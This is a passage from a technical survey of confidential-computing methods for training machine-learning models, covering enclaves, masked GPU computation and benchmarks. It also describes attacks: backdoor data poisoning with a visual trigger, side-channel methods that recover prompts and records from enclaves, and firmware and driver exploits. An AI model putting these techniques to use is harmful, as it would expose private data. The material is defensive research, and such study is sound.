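Zhang and colleagues write that Chiron assumes the provider has no interest in the customer's data. This is misleading, because Chiron's sandbox exists to stop the provider's training code from stealing that data.

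Zhang and colleagues argue more convincingly that hostile code in any sandbox could compress patient records and hide them in the output the sandbox allows. In Chiron, the main output is a model that only the hospital may query, so the provider gains little by hiding records there. But in Citadel the company receives the model, so a sandbox alone would not prevent this kind of leak.

Citadel's division also removes most of the covert channels found in Chiron, because the secret code receives only sums that the company is allowed to have anyway. But the company must publish all code that handles a record, including any special data preparation, and the hospitals again need someone who can read code.

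Splitting the code does not fully protect against a hostile model. Zhang and colleagues concede that the company could design a network that preserves its input data. They suggest keeping the finished model in an enclave or having a neutral body examine it.

The sum of the gradients can also reveal a single hospital's contribution if others collude. Suppose hospitals 1 to 4 share their records with the company. The company knows the model, so if it can reproduce their batches, it can compute their gradients, which add up to 7 in the example. It subtracts 7 from the total, 3, and gets −4, the gradient of hospital 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that collusion would require extra code in the enclaves, which the honest hospital would notice, but this calculation requires none. Chen and colleagues list collusion between hospitals and the company as a weakness of Citadel.

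CITADEL++, their successor system, changes what the masks add up to. They no longer cancel completely but leave random noise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i = \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \sigma^2 C^2 \mathbf{I}),$$

where $C$ is the maximum length of a gradient after clipping and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The company and the four hospitals would now get $-4 + \xi$, and none of them knows $\xi$. This gives hospital 5's patients differential privacy even if everyone else colludes. The noise enters the sum only once, so the model is no less accurate than with ordinary differentially private training.

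CITADEL++ also sandboxes the company's data-handling code, so it combines Chiron's approach with Citadel's. Chen and colleagues ran it in AMD confidential virtual machines and found it about as fast as Citadel and 7 to 543 times as fast as Pencil, a system that protects training with cryptography instead of enclaves.

### Finding out who supplied bad data

When nobody can see anyone else's records, a participant can contribute false ones without being noticed. Someone at one of the five hospitals might mislabel images by mistake. A malicious participant might add images with a small mark in the corner, all with the same label, so that the finished model gives that label to any image with the mark. This form of data poisoning creates a backdoor in the model. Myelin excludes this attack from consideration by assuming honest data. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on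 the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) make it possible to trace the bad data afterwards.

In CalTrain, the participants distrust the host and one another, and some may supply poisoned data. They agree on the training code beforehand and all receive the finished model. For each training image, CalTrain records the label, who supplied it, a hash of the image, and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is the list of numbers that the trained network's second-to-last layer produces for the image. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar fingerprints.

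When the model misclassifies an image, the user computes that image's fingerprint. CalTrain then looks for the closest fingerprints among training images with the label that the model wrongly gave. The investigators ask whoever supplied those images to hand them over, while everyone else's images stay private. They then use the hashes to check that the images they receive are the same ones.

Gu and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify any face with a certain mark as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a marked picture of the director Ridley Scott, all nine of the closest training images were poisoned. For a marked picture of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three of the nine were mislabelled pictures of women rather than poisoned ones. The researchers then checked all 1,000 images labelled as Buckley in the unpoisoned dataset and found that at least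 24.3% showed somebody else.

These are selected examples, and a similar fingerprint does not prove that an image caused the error. But the method narrows the search to a few images, whose owners can then explain them if they cooperate.

Unlike the other systems, CalTrain runs only the first layers of the network in the enclave, to save time and memory. The host runs the rest and sees the numbers passed between the two parts. The labels are not secret either. Because the host sees the enclave's output, Gu and colleagues had to find out how many layers the enclave must run before that output stops resembling the original image. They turned each layer's output into pictures and had a second network classify them. If it classified a picture much as it did the original, the picture still revealed something.

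For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the first three layers still revealed some images, so the first four had to be in the enclave. This slowed training by 8.1% on a desktop processor with SGX. The network's ten convolutional layers, which look for small patterns in an image, do most of the calculation. The slowdown ranged from 6% with two of them in the enclave to 22% with all ten.

The test shows what one network can recognise, and a determined attacker might recover more. CalTrain also relies on keeping the first layers secret from the host. Every participant receives a key to them, so a single participant working with the host could remove this protection. Gu and colleagues leave side channels to other defences, and their prototype assumes attestation has taken place but does not perform it.

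### Decision trees that hide how they grow

Like OblivML, Secure XGBoost (by Law and colleagues) assumes that the data owners trust the code but not the cloud or one another. Hiding the memory accesses of XGBoost, a popular method, takes a lot of work. For example, before growing a tree, the program has to list the distinct values of each measurement. With temperatures of 38.1, 37.2, 38.1 and 39.0, the oblivious version sorts them, replaces one 38.1 with a zero and adds its weight to the other. A second sort moves the zero to the end. The host sees the same operations on four entries whether or not any values repeat.

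Each data owner encrypts its records row by row so that several enclaves can share the work. The cloud might then leave out some patients or count others twice. To prevent this, each row includes its number and the total number of rows, both protected against changes. The enclaves use these to check that together they have loaded every row exactly once.

The large slowdowns reported earlier for the oblivious version were measured on real SGX machines with 112 MB of protected memory. Law and colleagues also name the telecommunications company Ericsson as a user, alongside the banks and Ant Financial. Ericsson brought together network operators that distrust one another so they could predict hardware faults in cell towers.

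Secure XGBoost's threat model excludes attacks based on timing, power use, rollback and speculative execution, and the system does not limit what the finished trees reveal. The 2026 system of Kirschte and colleagues, also for boosted trees, addresses timing attacks and leakage from the finished model.

### Keeping progress through a crash

Long training runs often stop early, for example because cloud companies sell spare capacity cheaply on condition that they can take it back at any time. Plinius keeps an encrypted copy of the model in persistent memory so that training can resume quickly. This memory is almost as fast as ordinary memory but keeps its contents without power. The owner of the data and model distrusts the cloud company, which may have physical access to the machine.

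After every training step, Plinius encrypts the parameters inside the enclave and writes them to persistent memory. A crash during the write could leave a mixture of old and new parameters, so Plinius keeps two copies and changes only one at a time. It can then always go back to a complete copy. The training data are also stored encrypted in persistent memory, so the program can continue after a crash without reloading them from disk.

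Yuhala and colleagues had no machine with both SGX and persistent memory, so they used two machines and simulated the missing part on each. On the machine with real persistent memory, saving a model was 3.2 times as fast as writing it to a solid-state disk, and restoring it was 3.7 times as fast. On the machine with real SGX, saving was 3.5 times as fast and restoring 2.5 times as fast for models that fit in protected memory. For larger models, both were 1.7 times as fast.

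They also stopped a training run nine times at random. It still finished in 500 steps, and its error fell almost as it did in an uninterrupted run. When they turned off parameter saving, training needed more than 1,000 steps in total.

Plinius assumes that the enclave code is correct and excludes side channels and denial of service from its threat model. It treats the network's design and settings as public. Its encryption detects whether the host has altered a saved model, but does not by itself prevent rollback.

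## Training on GPUs: disguise the data or trust the chip

The systems described so far do their protected work on ordinary processors, but large models are trained on graphics chips (GPUs), which multiply matrices much faster because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. In *DarKnight*, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021) found that a desktop GPU trained VGG16, an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters, about 120 times as fast as an SGX enclave. At that rate, a week of training on the GPU would take more than two years in the enclave.

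Early SGX's small memory caused part of the gap, because VGG16's parameters alone fill about 550 MB. Recent server processors have eased that limit and have special circuits for matrix arithmetic. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that when a small language model handles one query at a time, a protected GPU costs up to twice as much as these processors for the same output. The processors lose this advantage when the machine handles 128 queries together, and training normally uses large batches. Training also has to store gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer's running averages. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to train today's large models on a single machine, let alone inside an enclave on that machine.

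Researchers have found two ways to use GPUs anyway. One leaves the GPU unprotected and sends it only disguised numbers, and the other extends the protected region to include the GPU.

### Slalom: a mask that comes off after multiplication

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, divided the work of running a finished neural network between an enclave and an untrusted GPU in the same machine. Most of the work is multiplying inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and multiplication has a convenient property:

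$$W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.$$

The enclave can add a random mask $r$ to a patient's measurements, let the GPU multiply the sum by the weights $W$, and then subtract $Wr$. If a neuron has weights 3 and 2 and the patient's two measurements are 5 and 1, the correct result is $3 \times 5 + 2 \times 1 = 17$.

1. Before the measurements arrive, the enclave picks the mask (40, 63) and computes $3 \times 40 + 2 \times 63 = 246$.
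2. It adds the mask to the measurements and sends the GPU (45, 64).
3. The GPU returns $3 \times 45 + 2 \times 64 = 263$.
4. The enclave subtracts 246 and gets 17.

Ordinary addition doesn't hide the measurements completely. If they are never negative and masks range from 0 to 100, a masked value of 0 can only come from a measurement of 0. Slalom therefore rounds all values to whole numbers and computes with remainders after division by a prime. If the prime were 101, the GPU's 263 would become 61 and the stored 246 would become 44, and the difference would still be 17. Every masked value is equally likely whatever the measurement, so the masked value reveals nothing about the measurement. Slalom uses the prime $2^{24} - 3$, which is large enough for the results of the networks tested. The enclave must use each mask only once, because subtracting two values with the same mask would reveal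 the difference between two patients' measurements.

The enclave itself computes the nonlinear functions between layers, which account for only about 1.5% of VGG16's computation on a processor. It also checks the GPU's results with a method Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether $C = AB$, the enclave picks a random vector $s$ and compares $Cs$ with $A(Bs)$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Slalom repeats the check, and a GPU that returns a wrong result in a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of going undetected.

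With both masks and checks, Slalom was 10.7 times as fast as an SGX enclave alone on VGG16 and 4.1 times as fast on a variant of MobileNet, a network designed to need little computation. These figures exclude the time the enclave spends computing $Wr$ in advance, which is as much work as computing $Wx$. Slalom therefore helps most when the enclave has idle time before queries arrive.

### Why masks alone don't work for training

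During training, $W$ changes after every step. If a step changes the weights in the example from (3, 2) to (4, 2), the stored 246 becomes useless. The enclave would have to compute $4 \times 40 + 2 \times 63 = 286$, which takes as much work as multiplying the measurements by the weights directly.

Training also has to multiply two secret quantities. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $x$ and the error $\delta$ that comes back from the next layer, and both depend on the patient's record. With a mask on each, the GPU would compute

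$$(x + r)(\delta + s) = x\delta + xs + r\delta + rs.$$

The enclave can prepare $rs$ in advance, but the two middle terms contain secrets. Computing them takes at least as much work as computing $x\delta$ directly.

Tramèr and Boneh left private training as an open problem. They noted that the weights and gradients vary too much during training for Slalom's fixed rounding rule, and that Slalom reveals the weights $W$ to the GPU. The hospitals could not accept revealing them during training, since the weights contain information about their records.

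### Goten: both factors stay hidden

Ng, Chow and colleagues, in *Goten* (2021), hide both factors by using three servers run by different organisations, such as competing cloud companies. Two of the servers have an enclave and a GPU, and the third needs only a GPU. Both enclaves hold the records and the model, and they generate the same random numbers from shared seeds. The method adapts a technique that Beaver published in 1991. To multiply the secret numbers $a = 5$ and $b = 3$:

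1. The third server's GPU generates two random numbers that the enclaves also know, $u = 2$ and $v = 7$. It sends their product, 14, to both enclaves.
2. The enclaves compute $e = a - u = 3$ and $f = b - v = -4$.
3. They split $a$ at random into 9 and −4, and $b$ into 1 and 2.
4. The first GPU receives 9, 1, $e$ and $f$. It computes $9f + 1e = -33$.
5. The second GPU receives −4, 2, $e$ and $f$. It computes $-4f + 2e - ef = 34$.
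6. The enclaves add the three results: $14 - 33 + 34 = 15$.

The real calculations use matrices and remainders, as in Slalom. The third GPU does the work that Slalom's enclave had to do in advance, so the method still works even though the weights change at every step.

Each GPU alone receives only random numbers, but any two can recover the secrets. The first and second can add 9 and −4 to get $a = 5$. The first and third can add $e = 3$ and $u = 2$ to get the same result. So if one cloud company controlled any two of the servers, it could read the hospitals' records.

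Ng and colleagues also assume that the servers follow the protocol, and argue that the enclaves can ensure this. But attestation covers only the program in the enclave, not the GPU's calculations. The paper describes no check like Slalom's, so a GPU could return false results.

Goten also limits numerical precision. Standard GPU software could not do remainder arithmetic on whole numbers, so Goten stores them in a 64-bit decimal format with 53 significant bits. If the largest input value is $p$ and each result adds up $k$ products, the calculation is certain to be exact only if

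$$p^4 k^3 < 2^{53}.$$

With 300 products per result, $p$ can be at most about 135, and with 1,000 it can be at most about 54. Goten uses 8-bit numbers for these multiplications and rescales them in each step according to the largest value. It keeps the weights in a more precise format. Many layers add up more than 300 products, so Goten presumably relies on the actual sums staying well below the worst case.

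Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11, a smaller version of VGG16, on the CIFAR-10 images. Goten processed about 197,000 images an hour, 6.84 times as many as a standard framework running entirely in an SGX enclave. It also processed 133 times as many as Falcon, which uses only cryptography, although Falcon's network needed up to twice as much computation per image. A model trained with Goten reached 89% accuracy within 40 hours but, unlike the enclave-only model, did not reach 90% in 200 passes over the data.

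The GPUs account for only part of the speed-up. The nonlinear layers, which stay in the enclave, ran 8 times as fast as in the comparison system, while the layers sent to the GPUs ran 6.2 times as fast. Ng and colleagues attribute most of the gain in the nonlinear layers to better handling of SGX's small memory. The rented machines with GPUs had no SGX, so Ng and colleagues timed the enclave's work on a desktop computer and combined the two sets of measurements.

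### DarKnight: mixing several patients' data

DarKnight, the system of Hashemi and colleagues, needs only one enclave. It mixes the data of several patients with random noise and gives each GPU a different mixture. Suppose two patients have the values 5 and 3, the noise is 20 and the weight is 4:

| GPU | Mixture | Number sent | Number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first + second + noise | 28 | 112 |
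| 2 | first + 2 × second + noise | 31 | 124 |
| 3 | 2 × first + second + noise | 33 | 132 |

The enclave subtracts 112 from 124 to get 12, which is 4 × 3, and from 132 to get 20, which is 4 × 5. It never has to multiply the noise by the weight, so it can use new weights in every step. In the real system, the enclave chooses the proportions at random, keeps them secret and computes remainders modulo $2^{25} - 39$. This makes each mixture completely random to the GPU that receives it. An earlier version, *DarKnight* (2020), used ordinary decimal numbers, which leaked at most one bit of information from an image of a million pixels.

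GPUs that work together can remove the noise. In the example, the first two could subtract 28 from 31 and get the second patient's value. DarKnight can resist a group of $M$ GPUs by adding $M$ separate noise terms. It then needs $K + M$ GPUs to process $K$ patients at a time, and one more to check the results. With eight GPUs and four patients at a time, it can resist any three GPUs working together.

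Hashemi and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker has broken into some of the cloud's machines, but not all. They suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different companies. The assumption doesn't fit the five hospitals if they rent everything from the one cloud company they want protection from.

To compute the weight gradients, DarKnight gives the GPUs mixed inputs but lets them see the errors $\delta$ and the weights. Each GPU multiplies its mixture by a combination of the errors, and the enclave adds the results in proportions that cancel the noise. This gives the enclave only the sum of the gradients over the patients, which is all that training needs.

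The errors can reveal the labels, although Hashemi and colleagues argue that they need no protection because they do not contain the input data. In a standard classifier, the output error for each class is its predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. If the model gives three diagnoses the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. The negative number identifies the patient's diagnosis. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the weights can leak information about the inputs, and they recommend large batches to reduce this leak.

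In the DarKnight paper's tests, the system trained three networks on average 6.5 times as fast as an SGX enclave alone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point. Three unprotected GPUs were still 24 to 41 times as fast as DarKnight. Faster GPUs would hardly have narrowed this gap, because multiplications on the GPUs took only 4% of the time when DarKnight trained VGG16 without overlapping the enclave's work with the GPUs'. The enclave's nonlinear calculations took 50%, and disguising and moving the data took most of the rest.

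Some recent systems still combine an enclave with an untrusted GPU, but for other purposes. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) keeps small add-ons to a language model in enclaves while the main model runs on a GPU. The add-ons' owners train them beforehand on their own machines. Jin and colleagues train on ordinary GPUs and later recompute randomly chosen parts of the run in an enclave. This can expose a provider that did not train as agreed, but it doesn't hide the training data from the provider.

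### Extending the protected region to the GPU

In *Graviton* (2018), Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed an enclave for graphics chips. On an ordinary GPU, the host's driver software decides which program can use which part of the GPU's memory, so a hostile host can give itself access to another program's data. Graviton changes the GPU's command processor, which receives the driver's instructions, so that it keeps programs' memory separate. Programs exchange encrypted data with the GPU, and the host's driver, operating system and hypervisor remain untrusted. Volos and colleagues emulated the new features on existing Nvidia chips and measured overheads of 17–33%, mainly from encryption.

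Nvidia later built a confidential-computing mode into its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) note in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. It works together with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and the driver runs inside that machine. For the hospitals, training would go roughly as follows:

1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine with an operating system, Nvidia's driver and the training program. The GPU starts in confidential mode.
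2. The driver and the GPU agree on keys for an encrypted connection.
3. The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. The hospitals check both, which is safe only if nobody has stolen a key that can forge them.
4. If both are valid, the hospitals send the keys to their records.
5. The virtual machine encrypts each batch of records before it crosses PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. The GPU decrypts the batch and trains on it.

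Large jobs use several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 does not protect NVLink traffic, so protected H100s have to communicate through the host's processor. The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted, and the mode relies on that memory being hard to reach inside the chip's package. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory, but the Blackwell measurements below do not cover that.

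A protected GPU can run the hospitals' existing training program with few changes, and the hospitals don't have to rely on a second cloud company staying honest. But the trusted computing base is larger. It includes the virtual machine's operating system, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware, which is the built-in software that runs on small processors inside the chip. The hospitals have to trust Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD, because a design error or a stolen key at either manufacturer could expose the records.

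The mode also protects everything on the GPU as one unit. Cai and colleagues point out that it does not give different parties separate, individually attested enclaves. A software company's secret code would therefore still need a sandbox. The mode's threat model excludes side channels, including access patterns on the GPU.

### How much slower is protected training?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models on one machine with eight B200 chips. They ran each model with the protections of Intel TDX and the GPUs on, and again with both off. One model is dense, so every input uses all 41 billion parameters. They split its layers across the GPUs, which repeatedly combine their partial results within each step. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, which sends each input through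 only a few specialised parts on different GPUs.

| Model | Seconds per step without protection | Seconds per step with protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 | 15.8 | 1.13 |
| Dense, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 14.5 | 18.0 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 | 2.40 | 1.11 |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between the GPUs, since the matrix calculations were no slower. Their summary puts training overhead at 10–13%, but that range leaves out the FP8 result.

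They attribute that result to FP8's faster arithmetic, which shortens the step and so makes communication a larger share of it. But in their test the FP8 step was longer than the 16-bit step even without protection. Their NVLink measurements don't fully explain the 24% increase in step time either. On four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 11–18%, so even a step consisting only of such transfers would take at most about 22% longer. Other delays probably contribute. Very small transfers between GPUs took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, and each command that starts a calculation on a GPU took 15.7 instead of 3.45.

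The overhead also depends on the software. In a synthetic test that sent about 180 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the steps took 4% longer. In tests with trained language models on a single GPU, unmodified software lost 34–39% of its speed. With a different model and modified software, the median loss was about 1% or less.

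Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They did not audit any security properties and assumed that the protection works. The training tests used the company's own models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The authors did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

Asad and Grunseid also did not test training across several machines, which the largest models need. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU and then to the second GPU, with encryption along the way. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB per second for protected H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. At those speeds, sending the gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each,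 would take almost five seconds instead of about a third of a second. A new standard, TDISP, would let network cards and GPUs exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used do not support it yet.

#### A much higher estimate

Lee, Wang and colleagues found far larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). With four GPUs, protected training steps took on average 8.7 times as long as unprotected ones. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they took 41.6 times as long.

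Lee and colleagues used data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the GPUs add up their gradients, usually in a ring. Each GPU divides its gradient into pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own matching piece and passes the sum on. Once the sums are complete, the GPUs pass them round the ring again until every GPU has all of them. With $N$ GPUs, this takes $2(N-1)$ rounds, or six for four GPUs. In every round, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends, then decrypt what it receives and check it for tampering.

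Training software normally starts sending parts of the gradient while the GPU is still computing the rest. This saves time when the data isn't encrypted, but it creates many small messages that must each be encrypted and checked. Lee and colleagues combined them into larger messages, which reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

The two papers are hard to compare because they use different models and divide the work differently, but those differences cannot explain a factor of 40. On the Blackwell connections that Asad and Grunseid tested, large transfers lost less than a fifth of their speed, and even the smallest took only about four times as long. Encryption must have slowed each message far more in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their results show how much a poor match between training software and encryption can slow training, but they are not a good forecast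 for a Blackwell machine. For a single Blackwell machine, an overhead of 10–25% is the better estimate, though it rests on three comparisons from one company.

### Attacks through firmware and drivers

An attacker may not need to tamper with the hardware to defeat a protected GPU. In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) attacked designs for Arm's Mali GPUs that keep the trusted computing base small by leaving most of the driver untrusted. These designs protect data by encrypting it or by blocking the host's access to the memory that holds it. But a Mali GPU contains a small processor that schedules its work, and the host supplies that processor's firmware. Lu and colleagues found that the GPU did not verify this firmware and that the small processor could access the protected memory.

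The attacker needs control of the operating system, which an enclave is supposed to withstand. The attacker loads altered firmware when the GPU starts, then waits for the protected program to decrypt its data for the GPU. *FAARM* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate the firmware, notes that the attacker can then copy the data and change the GPU's results. In training, that would expose the patients' records and let the attacker alter the model.

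A design could check the firmware, but the check would have to be part of the trusted computing base. Lu and colleagues estimate that the firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines, while the designs they attacked have around 5,000 lines of trusted code. Arm's firmware is also closed, so outsiders cannot audit it. A design can therefore look small and easy to inspect only because its trusted code leaves out the firmware, which can read everything.

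Lu and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on Nvidia's GPUs, which have a separate security processor that verifies firmware. The confidential mode treats that firmware as trusted. But Nvidia has published few details about these internal processors, so the hospitals would have to take much of this protection on trust.

Driver flaws are another risk. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that needs only a seemingly harmless program running on the GPU. It exploits a flaw in Nvidia's driver and can take over the whole computer in less than 20 seconds. The researchers demonstrated it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that *Confidential LLM Inference* does not list among the models with a confidential mode.

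The attack therefore does not show that a host can break into a protected GPU, but it matters more for systems in which the training code itself may be hostile. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, next to the hospitals' records. If a company's secret training code could exploit a similar flaw there, it might escape its sandbox and read records it was not supposed to see.

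## Do access patterns leak enough to matter?

OblivML and Myelin use computing time to hide memory access patterns from the host. Chiron and the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs treat leaks through these patterns as out of scope. The disagreement is about how much the patterns reveal in practice and who should prevent the leaks.

The case for hiding access patterns is that the host can record exactly which memory pages an enclave accesses, and a data owner such as a hospital can't take back what has leaked. OblivML's measurements also showed that hiding them adds little overhead for dense neural networks.

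Hunt and colleagues concede that page-level attacks on enclaves can be "devastating". They look to manufacturers for a remedy because Chiron's code is secret and nobody can check it for obliviousness. They also point to research on detecting such attacks from inside the enclave.

Manufacturers have only partly addressed this leak. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) explains that Intel's TDX no longer lets the host edit the page tables that place a confidential virtual machine in memory. But the host can still have TDX block and unblock pages, which it needs to do when moving a virtual machine to another computer, and this reveals the same page accesses. AMD responded in its bulletin on *TDXRay* that the paper's techniques are already known, documented and out of scope for its own SEV-SNP. One can reasonably argue for leaving the problem to programmers, because hardware can't tell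 which data are secret, and hiding every access would slow down all programs, including those that leak nothing.

### What page accesses reveal

In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado showed how much a host can learn from page faults alone. If a program greets men and women with two different functions, stored on different pages, the page that causes a fault reveals the user's gender. Functions that share a page are harder to tell apart, but the pages visited just before usually identify them, and a sequence of two or three faults was typically enough.

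Xu and colleagues attacked ordinary programs in two systems that were meant to protect them from the operating system: Haven, which builds on SGX, and InkTag, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. They recovered complete text documents from single runs of a font-drawing library and a spelling checker, and the outlines of pictures from libjpeg, which decompresses JPEG images.

None of these is a machine-learning program, but training programs often use such libraries to prepare data. If the five hospitals supplied compressed scans, the host might obtain an outline of each scan before the network read it. Making the network oblivious would not prevent this leak, but the hospitals could avoid it by decompressing the scans before encrypting them.

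Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *PRIVADO*, attacked neural networks directly. Their target was ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The Torch framework implemented it with a branch, so the memory accesses showed which neurons were active. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker poses as an ordinary user and sends the model up to 10,000 images. For each image, it records the memory accesses and the model's answer.
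2. It trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the neurons that were active in the last layer or two.
3. It records the memory accesses for another user's encrypted image and applies the classifier.

For a four-layer network that recognised MNIST digits with 99% accuracy, the attacker identified the digit 97% of the time. For a small convolutional network with 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attacker identified the image's class 71% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time in both cases.

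These results assume that the attacker sees every address in full. Grover and colleagues explain that page faults could reveal the same branches if the operating system left the enclave only one page of memory at a time. The attack also depends on how the software computes ReLU. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) notes that libraries such as PyTorch typically use vector instructions, which need no branch. A current PyTorch program may therefore not have this leak, but confirming that requires checking its compiled code.

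Some newer software has reintroduced the leak to save computation. PowerInfer, a program for running language models, skips the weights of neurons whose output is zero. In the affected layer of Llama-2-7b, each neuron's weights fill 8 KB, or two memory pages, so page accesses show whether the neuron was active. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on PowerInfer inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The attackers watched just 100 neurons in the first layer and worked out the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They used their own copy of the model to rank the likely next tokens, then chose the first one that would activate the same neurons.

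The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so a user might not notice it. The attacker needs the weights of the underlying model but doesn't need to query it. If the victim had added a small private adapter to the model, watching 400 neurons was enough.

### What cache lines reveal

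A host that watches the processor's cache can often narrow a memory access down to a 64-byte line. This matters for embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each possible word or category, because the row a model reads corresponds directly to the secret word or category. Umar and colleagues cite an advertising dataset whose table for gender has only two rows, so a single access reveals the user's gender.

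In one demonstration, an SGX enclave on a recent server processor read a row from a 256-row table while a program on another core probed the shared cache. The row that the enclave had read showed up as a longer delay. Each row held 64 numbers, which take up several cache lines, so the attacker could identify the row without seeing detail finer than a cache line.

This was a small-scale demonstration. Umar and colleagues watched only 25 groups of cache lines and averaged ten measurements for each. They also assumed the attacker knew the table's physical address and when the lookup started. A hostile operating system could find the address, and it can see when a program enters an enclave.

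Hornetz and colleagues carried out a more complete attack on Intel TDX by combining page and cache observations. They targeted the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and looks up a number for each one in a table. They first spent about six hours sending their own prompts to find where each table entry was in memory. After that, they needed to observe a victim's prompt only once.

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 questions. With Llama 3.2, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original, and they recovered 287 questions exactly. With Gemma 3, the average similarity was 94.2%, and they recovered 316 exactly. In a separate test with invented customer profiles, they recovered complete credit-card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. The experiments ran entirely on a CPU, but tokenization normally takes place there even when a GPU runs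 the model, so they expect the attack to work against protected GPUs too.

An attacker with less control over the machine learns less. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), Gao and colleagues used an unprivileged program to watch the embedding lookups of a language model running outside any enclave on the same computer. Cache noise added false tokens and hid real ones, and the prompt's tokens appeared out of order. A host that controls page tables and scheduling can avoid much of this noise.

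### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Recent confidential virtual machines encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore tell whether a value has changed, even though it can't decrypt the value.

A host that compares the ciphertext before and after a write can learn secrets even from a program whose access pattern is perfectly oblivious. OblivML's k-means, for instance, uses dummy updates to hide which group a patient belongs to, but such a host could see which group's total had really changed. Early SGX processors prevented this by encrypting each write differently, but that method was hard to extend to large memories.

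On AMD's SEV-SNP, researchers have used repeated ciphertext to recover cryptographic keys. Intel TDX blocks the software version of this attack because its memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext when the host tries to read protected memory. That defense doesn't stop someone who records the traffic to the memory chips with an interposer.

### Which parts of a model leak

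Dense matrix products, which make up most of a neural network's work, are naturally oblivious. Umar and colleagues find that the attention and normalisation layers of language models are also naturally oblivious, as is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Choosing the most likely next word requires a comparison, but making that comparison oblivious adds less than 0.4% to text generation time. The leaks come from a few operations other than these.

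An embedding lookup reveals to the host which word or category the program is processing. In training, the program usually also updates the rows it looked up, so the host has a second chance to observe which rows were used.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights of each specialised part, or expert, fill many pages, so a host that tracks page accesses could see which experts are in use. When a batch contains thousands of tokens, nearly every expert is used, so the list of active experts reveals little. But the running time or the size of messages between machines could still reveal how many tokens each expert received. A program can hide these numbers by adding dummy tokens so that every expert processes the same number.

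The amount of computation reveals how long a text is, because a long discharge letter takes more work than a short note. Umar and colleagues do not try to hide this difference. The hospitals could pad every document to an agreed length, but the program would then waste time processing the padding.

There is much less evidence for GPUs. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, researchers have not systematically studied leaks from attention, stored intermediate results or speculative decoding inside trusted execution environments. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the host doesn't control the driver, so it probably can't block pages of GPU memory as it can on a processor, but it can still observe encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU. The lack of a published attack on training in this mode is weak evidence of safety because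 so few people have looked for one.

### How far the results apply to training

The attacks on neural networks described so far target finished models. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) provides more direct evidence about training. It studies federated learning, in which each hospital would train on its own machine and send its model changes to a server that combines them. To save bandwidth, participants often send only the largest changes, along with their positions in the model.

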